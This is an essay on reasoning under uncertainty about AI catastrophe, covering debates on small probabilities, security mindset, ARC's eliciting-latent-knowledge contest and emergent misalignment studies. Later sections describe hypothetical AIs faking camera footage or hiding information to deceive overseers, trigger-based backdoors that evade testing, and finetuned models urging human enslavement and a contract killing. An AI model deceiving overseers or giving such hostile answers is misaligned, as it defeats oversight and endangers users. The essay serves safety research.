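The philosopher David Thorstad objects to people giving an unsupported claim a modest probability, such as 1%, and then drawing large conclusions from it. His main example comes from longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. Some longtermists rely on the claim that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there for a very long time. Thorstad thinks this claim starts out implausible, and says its defenders often assign it a probability instead of giving evidence for it.

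He points out that anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes, including one in which everybody in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. Most such scenarios exclude one another, so at most a hundred of them can have a probability of 1%, and nearly all must have far less. An argument that relies on several claims with a probability of 1% is also much less likely to be right than one that relies on a single such claim. If it needs five, and they are independent, the chance that all are true is one in ten billion.

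Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers whom Thorstad criticises, replies that he was making a different point, about how to reason with several models at once. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a model on which an action is worth 1, and 1% confident in a model on which it is worth a million. The expected value is about 10,000, so it would be a mistake to use only the more likely model. His 1% was an illustration, and he was not trying to persuade people who think the true figure is negligible. He also denies that the person with the higher estimate always has the burden of proof, since people reasonably disagree about what is implausible to begin with.

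Chappell's arithmetic is correct as long as no other possibility cancels out the large one, and it has the same form as Ord and colleagues' formula. But the 1% is an input to that arithmetic, so Thorstad is right to ask where it comes from.

His objection is weaker against a catch-all than against a specific story about the far future. "This system will fail in some way that is not on the list" covers a huge number of stories, so it can be quite probable even if each of them is very unlikely. But he could fairly ask why the catch-all should be 30% rather than 3%, and the answer would need evidence, such as how often similar lists have turned out to be incomplete. Anyone who gives 30% to unknown failures and almost nothing to unknown solutions, or the reverse, should be able to explain the difference.

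## Staying unconvinced without a counterexample

People often reject an argument without being able to say what is wrong with it. This is sometimes stubborn, but it can be reasonable, depending on what else they know and how likely they were to find a mistake if there was one.

### Knowing that an argument misleads

Zeno of Elea argued that nobody can cross a room. A walker must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, then half of what remains after that, and nobody can finish an endless series of tasks. Many people can't find the mistake in this argument, but they know there is one because they have crossed rooms.

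In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl uses cases like this to build a general defence of staying unconvinced. Someone may spend significant time with an argument, find each step compelling and be unable to expose a flaw. Fantl calls such an argument "apparently flawless" to that person, but argues that she may still know it is misleading. Nobody should believe that 1 = 0 because of a trick proof, or that a rabbit appeared from nowhere because a magician pulled it out of a hat that looked empty. Fantl thinks the same can be true of arguments about controversial questions in politics, religion and science.

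His reason is that failing to find a flaw in an argument is often weak evidence for its conclusion. People are easily fooled by clever but misleading arguments, especially ones that use methods they don't know well. An amateur can therefore sometimes keep her knowledge in a situation where an expert would lose it.

As an example with invented figures, suppose an argument for a true conclusion has a 90% chance of seeming flawless to anyone who studies it. An argument for a false conclusion has a 50% chance of seeming flawless to an amateur, but only a 1% chance of seeming flawless to an expert. Now suppose an amateur and an expert each study the same argument and find no flaw.

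| Credence in the conclusion beforehand | Amateur's credence afterwards | Expert's credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 48% |
| 50% | 64% | 99% |

An amateur who was nearly sure the conclusion was false can remain nearly sure, but one who had no idea should become noticeably more confident in it. Fantl's defence therefore works only for people with strong independent evidence against the conclusion, and he accepts that people can sometimes lose knowledge when they meet an apparently flawless argument against it.

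People who argue about superintelligence rarely have such evidence. Nobody has seen an aligned superintelligence, or seen every way of building one fail. An optimist who treats an impossibility proof as another of Zeno's puzzles assumes he already knows alignment is possible, which is the point in dispute. A pessimist who dismisses every safety argument this way makes the same mistake.

A doubter can do better by finding another case where the same reasoning leads to a conclusion everyone knows is false. For example, Yao's argument from counting Boolean functions would also show that nobody can make a chip that multiplies. Someone who notices this can reject the argument with great confidence before working out which step fails.

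The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne agrees that people can dismiss arguments they can't refute, but gives a different reason. Someone who can't fault an article by tobacco-funded scientists can still dismiss it because she knows that informed observers agree that smoking causes cancer, and that the scientists had a motive to mislead. Without that knowledge, Ballantyne thinks, an amateur's feeling that something is obviously false is unreliable, because it isn't based on a representative sample of the evidence. He also thinks she should be uncomfortable keeping a belief only because she never learned enough to see the force of the objection.

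An amateur who can't find the flaw in an argument about smoking can reasonably presume that an expert would see it, because experts have settled the question. But well-informed people's estimates of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe run from about 10% to 99.99%, so a reader who can't fault an argument about superintelligence can't assume that experts have found a flaw in it.

Fantl also concludes that someone who knows an argument is misleading shouldn't engage with it open-mindedly, which for him means being willing to lower her confidence if she can't find the flaw. Often she shouldn't engage with it at all, because admitting that her mind is closed will put the other person off, while hiding it is deceptive. Miriam Schleifer McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, mostly accepts the point about open-mindedness but is more hopeful about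 talking to the other person. If a friend has been drawn into a conspiracy theory, one can be tactful about one's own opinion without lying, try to understand how it happened, and hope that he changes his mind.

McCormick's advice is for people who know the other person is wrong. In most disputes about superintelligence, neither side knows this, so each should be willing to learn from the other. Someone who is 70% confident also has less to hide, since they can say so without giving offence.

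### When being persuaded is no evidence

Scott Alexander recommends staying unconvinced by some arguments even when you can't refute them. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and finding it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so foolish. The rebuttals to the rebuttals were just as convincing, and this went on for several more rounds.

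Alexander escaped by reading other cranks. One traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and another to waves from a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but they couldn't all be true. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors of archaeology. If someone now offers him a brilliant argument that the Bronze Age was completely different from what historians think, he will agree that it makes sense and refuse to change his mind.

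He defends this with probability theory. If false arguments would convince him as often as true ones, being convinced is no evidence, and he should "stick with" his prior. In the example above, the amateur would have a 90% chance of finding the argument flawless whether or not its conclusion is true, so her credence would not change.

This defence applies to superintelligence better than Fantl's does, because it relies only on what someone knows about her own judgement. A reader can test herself as Alexander did. If Yampolskiy's case for impossibility convinced her and then Roko's proof of possibility did too, at least one of them is wrong. At least four are wrong if she has been convinced by five arguments for mutually incompatible conclusions.

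But the defence only justifies leaving one's confidence unchanged. A reader who began at 50% and learns to distrust her reactions is still at 50%, and she isn't justified in calling the argument false. She must also distrust the arguments she likes. If she ignores a clever case for impossibility because clever cases are easy to make, she can't then rely on a clever case for safety. If an earlier argument of the same kind produced her present opinion, she has to give up that opinion as well.

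Alexander limits the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He concedes that people who never learn this helplessness are the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong, though they are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky. If everyone ignored strange arguments, nobody would notice a new danger from AI or a new way to prevent it.

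Non-experts can also check more than the policy allows for. Someone who can't judge a long argument as a whole may still be able to check one calculation in it or try one step on a simple example. False arguments fail such checks more often than true ones, so passing them is evidence for an argument, even to someone who distrusts her general impression of it.

### Blocking attacks and removing assumptions

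Someone who doubts that a design is safe can look for a way it could fail. If they find none, how strongly that supports the design's safety depends partly on whether the designers had any reason to expect the search to find nothing, other than having blocked every failure they thought of.

Yudkowsky (2017) makes this distinction for computer security in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines how an attacker might get in and blocks each route. A programmer with a security mindset (Bruce Schneier's term) also wants a positive reason to expect that no attack will work, and wants that reason to depend on as few assumptions as possible.

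Yudkowsky's main example is a computer that stores its users' passwords in a file. The ordinary paranoid worries that an attacker will read the file, so he hides it in a protected part of the disk, then encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. He could go on to encrypt the key, and hide seven keys in seven places. But an attacker who can read the whole disk can collect the seventh key about as easily as the first, and each new piece of protective code may contain a bug that lets her in.

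The better solution is to store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is a scrambled version that is easy to calculate from the password but extremely hard to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what she typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who steals the file still doesn't have a password to type, so security no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the disk. The designer should still protect the file, in case somebody finds a way to reverse the hash.

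Yudkowsky suggests an exercise for finding such assumptions. The designer writes down why she believes the system is safe, then rewrites each reason until it states a plain fact, without words like "enough" or "too hard". "Nobody can guess the password" might become two claims: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (it is as hard to guess as a random choice among 2^50 possibilities), and no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. The limit on guesses in turn depends on further facts:

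- The system makes each connection wait a second between attempts.
- The attacker gives up within a month.
- She uses fewer than 300,000 connections at once.

These facts allow at most about 780 billion guesses. Since 2^50 is about 1,100 trillion, even a trillion guesses at one password would succeed less than 0.1% of the time. Someone who doubts the conclusion can now dispute a particular number, for example by pointing out that many people choose "password", which has far less than 50 bits of entropy.

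The same approach applies to AI. Yudkowsky once discussed how to stop a system from improving itself dangerously while its programmers slept, and the other person replied that such fast improvement was unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that safety shouldn't depend on that guess. The system should measure its own improvement and, if it exceeds a set limit, suspend itself until a programmer has checked the changes. It should also use only methods an operator has approved, so that nobody has to notice a bad one in time to forbid it.

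These measures still depend on the system gauging its improvement correctly and actually stopping. Yudkowsky also tries to write a factual statement of why training would not produce a network that plans to kill its programmers. He says the result still contains too many goals and wishes to qualify as factual. He has a clear idea of what a good safety argument would look like, but he does not have such an argument for a superintelligence.

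One commenter, who had recently taken a computer security course, doubted that security mindset and ordinary paranoia differ in kind. The course's exam scores formed a single hump, whereas two distinct kinds of people might have produced two. The commenter thought that most insecure software comes from organisations that lack even ordinary paranoia. This is a good objection to treating security mindset as a rare gift, but a sound reason why no attack can work is still better evidence than a record of blocked attacks, because it also covers attacks nobody has listed.

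Adding protections can make a system weaker. *AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment and mathematics, gives the example of the German Enigma machine. Its designers added a reflector that sent each letter back through the rotors to scramble the message further. But the reflector also prevented the machine from ever encoding a letter as itself, which greatly helped the Allied codebreakers.

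### Does a doubter owe a demonstration?

Computer hackers say "POC or GTFO" to people who claim to have found a weakness but can't exploit it. POC stands for proof of concept, and GTFO is a rude way of telling them to leave. In *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, a writer who goes by lc argues that AI safety needs more of this attitude.

One of lc's reasons is that people reward alarm too much. Nobody notices when a company doesn't get hacked. An expert who warns of an attack looks prescient if it happens, and people forget the warning if it doesn't. Researchers who want credit therefore benefit from listing everything that could go wrong. Security researchers also earn more when the dangers look larger.

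Another reason is that imagined attacks usually fail on details. Newcomers keep finding attacks that "almost" work, because competent engineers have already thought of them. lc compares these newcomers to chess players who "see ghosts" and lose because they defend against threats that aren't on the board.

lc imagines a conversation in the 1980s between a programmer and a critic who once heard somebody describe a type of attack at a party. The critic warns that software written in the language C can overwrite its own memory. If they only talk, they agree on a defence against an attack that normally can't happen. If the programmer demands a demonstration, the critic spends eight weeks building one. He learns that his original idea was wrong and that the real problem is worse, and the two of them choose a defence that would stop the attack he built. lc admits that a cleverer attack would still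 get past it.

One commenter pointed out that nobody wants a working demonstration of a misaligned superintelligence, and proposed a softer rule, "POC || admit you're unsure", meaning that people should offer a proof of concept or admit they're unsure. That seems right for someone who predicts a particular failure. But someone who claims only that a new system probably has some flaw can rely on how similar systems have fared. Firefox's developers, for example, treat crashes that show signs of memory corruption as security problems. They presume that an attacker could exploit some of them with enough effort, because people have exploited many similar bugs before.

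AI safety doesn't have a comparable track record for superintelligence, but an argument can also substitute for a demonstration. In 2006, cryptographers held a conference on codes that could withstand quantum computers, although the largest number anyone had factored with Shor's algorithm, the relevant quantum method, was 15. They had a mathematical argument that a large enough quantum computer would break the codes in common use.

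We can also put the objection in terms of probability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a design has a serious flaw. Critics have a 95% chance of thinking up a convincing failure story if the flaw exists, and an 80% chance even if the design is sound. Hearing such a story should then raise the probability of a flaw only to 54%. Suppose a working demonstration is harder to produce, with a 40% chance if there is a flaw and a 2% chance if there isn't (perhaps because the demonstration used an unrealistic copy of the system). A demonstration should raise the probability of a flaw from 50% to 95%, while a failed attempt to produce one should lower it only to 38%.

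So lc is right that a demonstration deserves much more credit than a story. But if a developer demands a demonstration for every doubt and nobody provides one, that doesn't prove the design is safe.

### Telling stories about failure

*My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes a method for researchers who can't yet build demonstrations. Christiano wants to avoid AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction, which he calls egregiously misaligned. He proposes a way to train an AI, then looks for a plausible story in which it leads to such a system. One such story is enough for him to change or replace the proposal, even if the story is unlikely to come true. He also rejects a proposal if it makes the AI much less useful than its unaligned competitors.

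He gives three examples, each of which tries to repair the one before.

In the human feedback approach, an AI predicts what its cameras would show if it carried out various plans. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI looks for plans whose videos they would rate highly. This could fail if the AI understands the world better than the raters do. It could then find a plan to quietly gather resources, take over the cameras and show people pleasant fake footage, which they would rate higher than footage of anything it could achieve honestly.

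AI assistants can help the raters by pointing out consequences they would have missed. But the main AI may have learned things the assistants can't, such as which programs are running on a computer outside the cameras' view, through a huge search that nobody can divide into smaller tasks for the assistants. If people trust the main AI's predictions, they face the first problem again, and if they don't, they lose much of what made the AI useful.

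**Understandable models.** People search only for models of the world that a human can understand with help, and choose one that predicts the videos well. Christiano's first story of how this could fail was that the model might represent everything in terms of atoms, and so predict the videos without explicitly representing the things people care about. He then noticed that this story is inconsistent, because a computer can't simulate in full detail a world that contains that computer. He repaired the story by assuming that the model uses concepts simpler than human ones but alien to us.

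The last example answers part of lc's complaint. Christiano tests his failure stories as well as his proposals, adding detail to each story to see whether it contradicts something he knows. That should rule out some imaginary failures, but his standard for a failure story is low. When another researcher asked how compelling a story has to be, he replied that he considers one plausible until somebody proves it implausible. His method will therefore reject some proposals that would have worked in practice.

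Christiano estimated a 25% to 50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody can tell a plausible failure story. He said the optimistic end came from a "soup of optimistic intuitions", which he thought could justify 50% but not confidence. This estimate differs from his probability that aligned superintelligence is possible, because a strategy with a plausible failure story might still work, and one with no known failure story might still fail.

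He doesn't expect a proof of safety even if the method succeeds. At best, he expects convincing arguments and several years of people trying and failing to find a plausible story of how the method would fail. Experiments might still reveal failures that nobody anticipated, and making the strategy work would take a lot of engineering. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, in which case only experiments would matter.

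One commenter ranked standards for a safety argument. The weakest was having a story about how the design works, a stronger one was finding no plausible failure, and the strongest was a step-by-step argument, from concrete and probably true premises, that the design won't fail. Christiano agreed that the strongest standard, which is close to Yudkowsky's, is stricter than his own. He thinks that researchers who have looked for a failure story for a long time without finding one can start asking why, and try to write an argument that there can't be one.

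If every proposal fails, Christiano would try to combine the failure stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible, which he counts as a second kind of success. Such an account would be better evidence for impossibility than a list of failed attempts, because it would identify what the attempts had in common and let others look for a design without that feature.

### The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

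In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, invited the public to try the method on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). This is the problem of training an AI to answer simple questions honestly when it knows more than the people asking.

The standard example is an AI that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, predicts what will happen and what the camera will show. Another, the reporter, answers people's questions about the diamond. The trainers want the reporter to be a translator, which puts the predictor's information into plain answers. They may instead get a human simulator, which gives the answers that a person watching the video would believe. As long as people understand what they are seeing, the two give the same answers, so they score equally well in training. But if a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a picture of it, the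 translator reports the theft while the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required a winning proposal to handle every counterexample that the center had described so far. A prize therefore meant that the judges needed a new counterexample, not that the proposal solved the problem. The center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the judges evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end, there were 197 proposals. The center's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

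Sam Marks won a prize for proposing to penalise reporters whose answers change sharply when the world has changed only slightly. For example, a thief might put a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond. This takes a second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth it happens between two frames of the video. For the translator, the ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same. The human simulator reports nine thefts and then reports that the diamond is safe, so the penalty should catch it. The center's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" changes such a predictor's memory only slightly but reverses the meaning, so an honest translator's answers would also change sharply.

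Many people suggested rewarding the reporter if another AI found its answers useful, on the theory that the truth is more useful than a person's mistaken beliefs. The reporter could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words, so contestants proposed allowing only short answers and requiring them to be consistent. The center replied that the reporter could still hide information in answers that nobody can check, such as those about events on the dark side of the moon. Asking only relevant questions might not solve this, because people might also be unable to check whether someone had tampered with the camera.

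Other contestants wanted to compress the predictor's knowledge until too little remained to simulate a human. The center objected that the best compression might itself work by simulating a human, but admitted it didn't know whether any computer could feasibly do this.

The center published counterexamples to families of proposals that covered about 90% of the submissions. This is strong evidence that people can't easily see the flaws in their own proposals, but weaker evidence that the proposals would fail in practice. Several counterexamples need pessimistic assumptions about how the predictor works, and the judges gave prizes partly because a proposal had forced them to make one.

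The contest is also only weak evidence that the problem has no solution. It lasted about two months, and most submissions explored approaches that the center had already considered. The 197 proposals were therefore far from 197 independent attempts. The contestants may have converged because few approaches exist, or because they had similar training and missed the same ones. The Alignment Research Center kept working on ELK and later published a paper on an open mathematical problem that had become central to its approach.

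### What a failed search is worth

The value of a search that finds nothing depends on its detection power, the chance that it would find a flaw if there were one. Let p be the credence in a flaw before the search and d the detection power. If the search never reports a flaw that isn't there, then the credence after finding nothing is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

The numerator is the probability that there is a flaw and the search missed it. The denominator is the total probability of finding nothing.

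| Credence in a flaw beforehand | After a search with 20% power | With 50% power | With 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% |
| 95% | 94% | 90% | 66% |

If someone starts out thinking a flaw is 50% likely, a failed search with 90% power lowers that to 9%, but one with 20% power lowers it only to 44%. The bottom row is for fields where most new designs turn out to be flawed. Arbital describes cryptography as such a field and recommends the same presumption for AI safety. Someone who accepts that presumption should still think a flaw more likely than not after an excellent search has found none.

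A designer who searches alone for flaws in their own design usually has a low chance of finding them. Schneier warned that anyone can invent a security system "that he himself cannot break". Philip Zimmermann, who later created the encryption program PGP, devised a cipher in college that he thought even intelligence agencies couldn't crack. Years later he found the same cipher in introductory textbooks, where breaking it was a homework exercise.

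Outsiders can help, but their number matters less than how differently they think. Ten independent searches with 20% power each have a combined power of 89%. But if 40% of possible flaws are of kinds that none of the searchers would recognise, the combined power can't exceed 60% however many people search, and finding nothing can't lower a 50% credence that a flaw exists below 29%. The seven hidden keys had the same weakness, because one way of reading the disk defeats them all.

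One way to measure detection power is to plant known flaws and count how many the searchers find. If they find 18 out of 20, their power is about 90% for flaws of that sort. But the planted flaws may be easier to find than the real ones, and they can't include kinds of flaws that nobody has thought of.

Detection power also depends on how the flaw would be found after the search. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a program accepts a kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2,400 different inputs, and misbehaves on 10^100 of them. A tester who tried a billion random inputs a second would almost certainly find none of these before the end of the universe. If users' inputs were also random, the flaw wouldn't matter, because users wouldn't find it either. But an intelligent attacker who understood the program might find it quickly. Random testing is therefore very weak evidence about what a superintelligence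 would do if it looked for ways around its restrictions.

### What an unconvinced person can say

If someone says only "I'm not convinced", the other side has nothing specific to respond to and can't tell whether she thinks the conclusion is false or only that nobody has established it. Even without a counterexample, she can be more useful by saying which step she trusts least, what kind of evidence is missing, how confident she is and what would change her mind.

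For example, someone might give 10% credence to Landry and Ellen's claim that every self-sustaining superintelligence will eventually end biological life. She is least convinced by the step that no system can remove runaway parts faster than they multiply. Its defenders support this step with analogies, but she would want a proof that covers machines that constantly check and restore their own software. If independent mathematicians confirmed such a proof, she would raise her credence above 50%. If engineers built a self-repairing factory that kept runaway parts under control for years despite attempts to sabotage it, she would lower her credence below 5%.

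When she doubts a safety claim, she should also say how much of her doubt comes from its weakest step. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that a design has a serious flaw, with 15 percentage points coming from the assumption that the system will behave after deployment as it did in tests, and 25 from flaws she can't name. If she mentions only the assumption, the developers may fix that problem and feel cheated when she is still at 25% or a little higher. If she gives both figures, they know from the start that they also need a better search for flaws. She can tell them that her 40% would fall to about 6% if outsiders who had found nine out of ten planted flaws searched for real ones of every kind, with the same success rate, and found none.

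## Experiments on failures that people did not foresee

Someone who sets aside 25 percentage points for flaws she can't name is guessing how much she has missed. Psychologists have measured how well people make this kind of guess, using a list of reasons why a car might not start. AI researchers learned something similar by accident when their experiments produced failures few of them expected.

### The car that won't start

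A fault tree is a diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use them to estimate risks that are too new or too rare for statistics, such as a leak from a nuclear waste store. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when branches are missing.

Students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and divided the 100 among the headings on a tree of possible causes. The full tree had six named headings, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students instead saw a pruned tree with only three of the named headings. Everyone was told that the named headings probably didn't cover every possibility.

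If students had allowed fully for the missing headings, they would have moved those headings' entire share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results, including those for professional mechanics. The last column below shows how much of the missing share actually moved.

| Group | Missing headings | "All other problems", full tree | Pruned tree, if consistent | Pruned tree, actual | Part of the missing share that moved |
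|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

People assigned most of the missing share to the headings they could still see. For example, students blamed the battery for 26% of failures when they saw the full tree but 43% when they saw the first pruned tree.

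The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share, while students with the same tree moved 16%. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the pruned one, so the size of their advantage over the students is uncertain.

The experiment measures consistency and not accuracy, because the psychologists didn't compare the answers with records of real breakdowns. Even the students who saw the full tree may have underestimated "all other problems". In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought that starting failures overall were less likely. This is worrying because a developer's short list of dangers may likewise lower a reader's estimate of the total risk.

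In *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988), Dubé-Rioux and Russo found the same bias among hospitality managers. Their remedy was to have people think of more causes themselves.

That remedy can backfire. In the experiments reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who generated many causes gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who generated few. Those asked for many found it difficult, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. People who knew little about the subject judged by how easily causes came to mind, while those who knew more relied on the causes themselves. Nobody knows much about how superintelligences fail, so a team that runs out of ideas after an hour might wrongly conclude that its list is nearly complete.

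### Why people underrate what is missing

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations of the bias. People may find it hard to think of causes that have no heading (availability). They may be unsure where a cause belongs (ambiguity), so that someone who sees no ignition heading counts a bad spark plug as an engine problem. Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). Availability was a broad problem and ambiguity made it worse, but credibility explained none of the bias. Trusting the author of a list is often reasonable, so credibility would have given the participants a fair excuse.

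Fox and Clemen (2005) suggest another explanation in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. People may start by giving every heading an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. People who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but even top experts in decision analysis showed some. A later replication of related work, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supports the general effect, but the effect depended on context more than expected.

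A tendency to give each heading an equal share can't fully explain the car experiment. With four headings, an equal share is 25%, so a pull from 47% towards that share would not have brought the students' estimate down to 14%.

This bias can push an estimate in either direction. Someone who divides failure into nineteen headings and leaves one for success will tend to overestimate the probability of failure, and a list that divides up the ways to succeed will have the opposite effect. A pessimist who lists four approaches to alignment and then "some other approach" is also likely to give too little probability to solutions nobody has thought of. A simple check is to give similar groups of experts lists that divide the same possibilities differently. If their totals disagree, the layout of the list is affecting their estimates.

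The right correction for the bias depends on how much is missing from the list. The mechanics gave "all other problems" about half of what they should have, so doubling their estimate would roughly correct it, but the same multiplier may be wrong for engineers working from a different list. The psychologists knew how much was missing because they had removed the branches themselves, whereas nobody knows how much is missing for superintelligence.

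### Very long odds

People are also too confident in their judgments about things on the list. In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, 66 people chose which of two causes of death was more common and then gave the odds that they were right.

| Odds they gave | Answers that should have been right | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 71% |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
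| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | 99.9999% | 90% |

A second group first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds, but it helped only somewhat. When they gave odds of 50 to 1 or more, they were right 83% of the time.

A literal 99.99% credence means odds of about 10,000 to 1. When people answered questions about causes of death from judgment alone, the answers that felt almost certain were wrong about one time in ten. Claims about superintelligence are very different from those questions, and a mathematician with a carefully checked proof may be justified in giving odds of 10,000 to 1.

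Specialists can do badly too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it. If their errors had been independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. More likely, they relied on similar methods and so made similar errors.

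Slovic and colleagues also list ways experts overlook paths to disaster. One is to assume that parts of a system will fail independently when something connects them. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems, but their electrical cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

The best-known surprise in recent AI safety research also came from an unexpected connection. Developers often finetune a language model, meaning they train it further on a narrow set of examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. The answer to each task was code with a security hole that the answer didn't mention. The researchers expected the model to learn only this narrow task. It did learn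 the task, and wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

The model also gave hostile or dangerous answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested a contract killing to a user who was tired of her husband. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the same training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

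They ran several variations to find out what caused it:

- Models that they finetuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned.
- When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to use in a class, the same code did not produce the effect either.
- Models that they trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but without the same broad hostility. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests.
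- Models that they trained to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present.

The second variation suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters as well as the code itself. A referee for *Nature* thought this read too much into the model, and suggested that a request from a student might just supply a harmless context. Either way, a small change to the training examples made a large difference to the model's behavior on other subjects. The last variation is a problem for testers, because a test that never includes the trigger cannot detect the misbehavior.

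Betley and colleagues also produced the effect without code. They told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. It often chose numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and finetuned a model on the resulting 14,927 sequences. This model gave misaligned answers too, most often when the question's format resembled that of the training examples.

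### Could anyone have predicted it?

Jan Betley's team was not looking for the effect. In an account quoted in the blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*, Betley explains that the team had trained the insecure-code models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own behavior. The team also asked the models whether they were aligned with human values. The models gave themselves low scores, so the team decided to check whether those scores were accurate.

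Before publishing, the team asked researchers who did not know the results to judge how surprising each result on a long list of possible experimental results would be. The list included the real results. According to Owain Evans, who supervised the research, the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the mentions of Hitler.

The students in the car experiment underrated causes that their tree had left out, whereas the researchers in the survey were surprised by a result that was on the list in front of them. Listing a possible failure is therefore not enough, since experts may still consider it too unlikely to test for. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* gives stronger evidence that the failure was unlisted, because it says that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had predicted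 this type of behavior.

After the announcement, many people said the result was obvious. Colin Fraser had actually predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, but he said he was still surprised. His prediction resembles a catch-all, which can be correct even if nobody can use it to decide what to test for.

A referee made a more technical version of the same complaint in the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper. Earlier research had found a single direction in a model's internal activity that controls whether it refuses requests, so the referee thought it unsurprising that narrow training could undo refusal everywhere. But the insecure-code models usually still refused harmful requests, and being unable to refuse would not make a model volunteer praise for Hitler. The earlier finding makes it less surprising that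 one change can have broad effects, but it doesn't predict the particular effects seen here.

Yudkowsky said he wouldn't have predicted this result, and called it possibly the best AI news of 2025 up to then. He reasoned that if teaching a model one bad habit makes it bad in general, then its good habits must be connected, and training might strengthen them together. He didn't expect that connection to last in a superintelligence, which he thinks would separate its goals from its abilities more cleanly. Still, an unforeseen result can reveal a possible method of alignment as well as a new way to fail.

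### How large and how general the effect is

The 20% figure depends heavily on the model and the questions. The referee pointed out that the main test used only eight questions, and that misalignment was lower on another 48 that the team had chosen in advance. On those, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. Betley and colleagues replied that they wanted to show that the effect exists. They said that its exact size varies, and that GPT-4.1 had much higher rates on the same questions. They added that a model that tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so only a few percent of the time.

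Their reply is convincing on the narrow point, since the original model gave no misaligned answers and even a few percent is an increase. The referee's criticism still matters to anyone using 20% or 50% as a measure of danger. The *Nature* paper itself says that its tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

Later studies found the effect with other training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained chat models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. (A model organism is an AI system that researchers deliberately give a fault so they can study it.) The models came from three families and had 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. According to the *Peer Review File*, misalignment reached 40%, and more than 95% of the answers were coherent. In two of the three families,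 larger models were more prone to misalignment.

Another group trained models on subtly harmful advice, and found large differences between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the open model Qwen3-32B:

| Subject of the harmful advice | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 | Misaligned answers, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 48% | 18% |
| Law | 40% | 5% |
| Security | 51% | 14% |

Testing a weaker model first would not have given a reliable warning. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, showed almost no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, so a developer who tested only that model could reasonably have concluded that the training was harmless.

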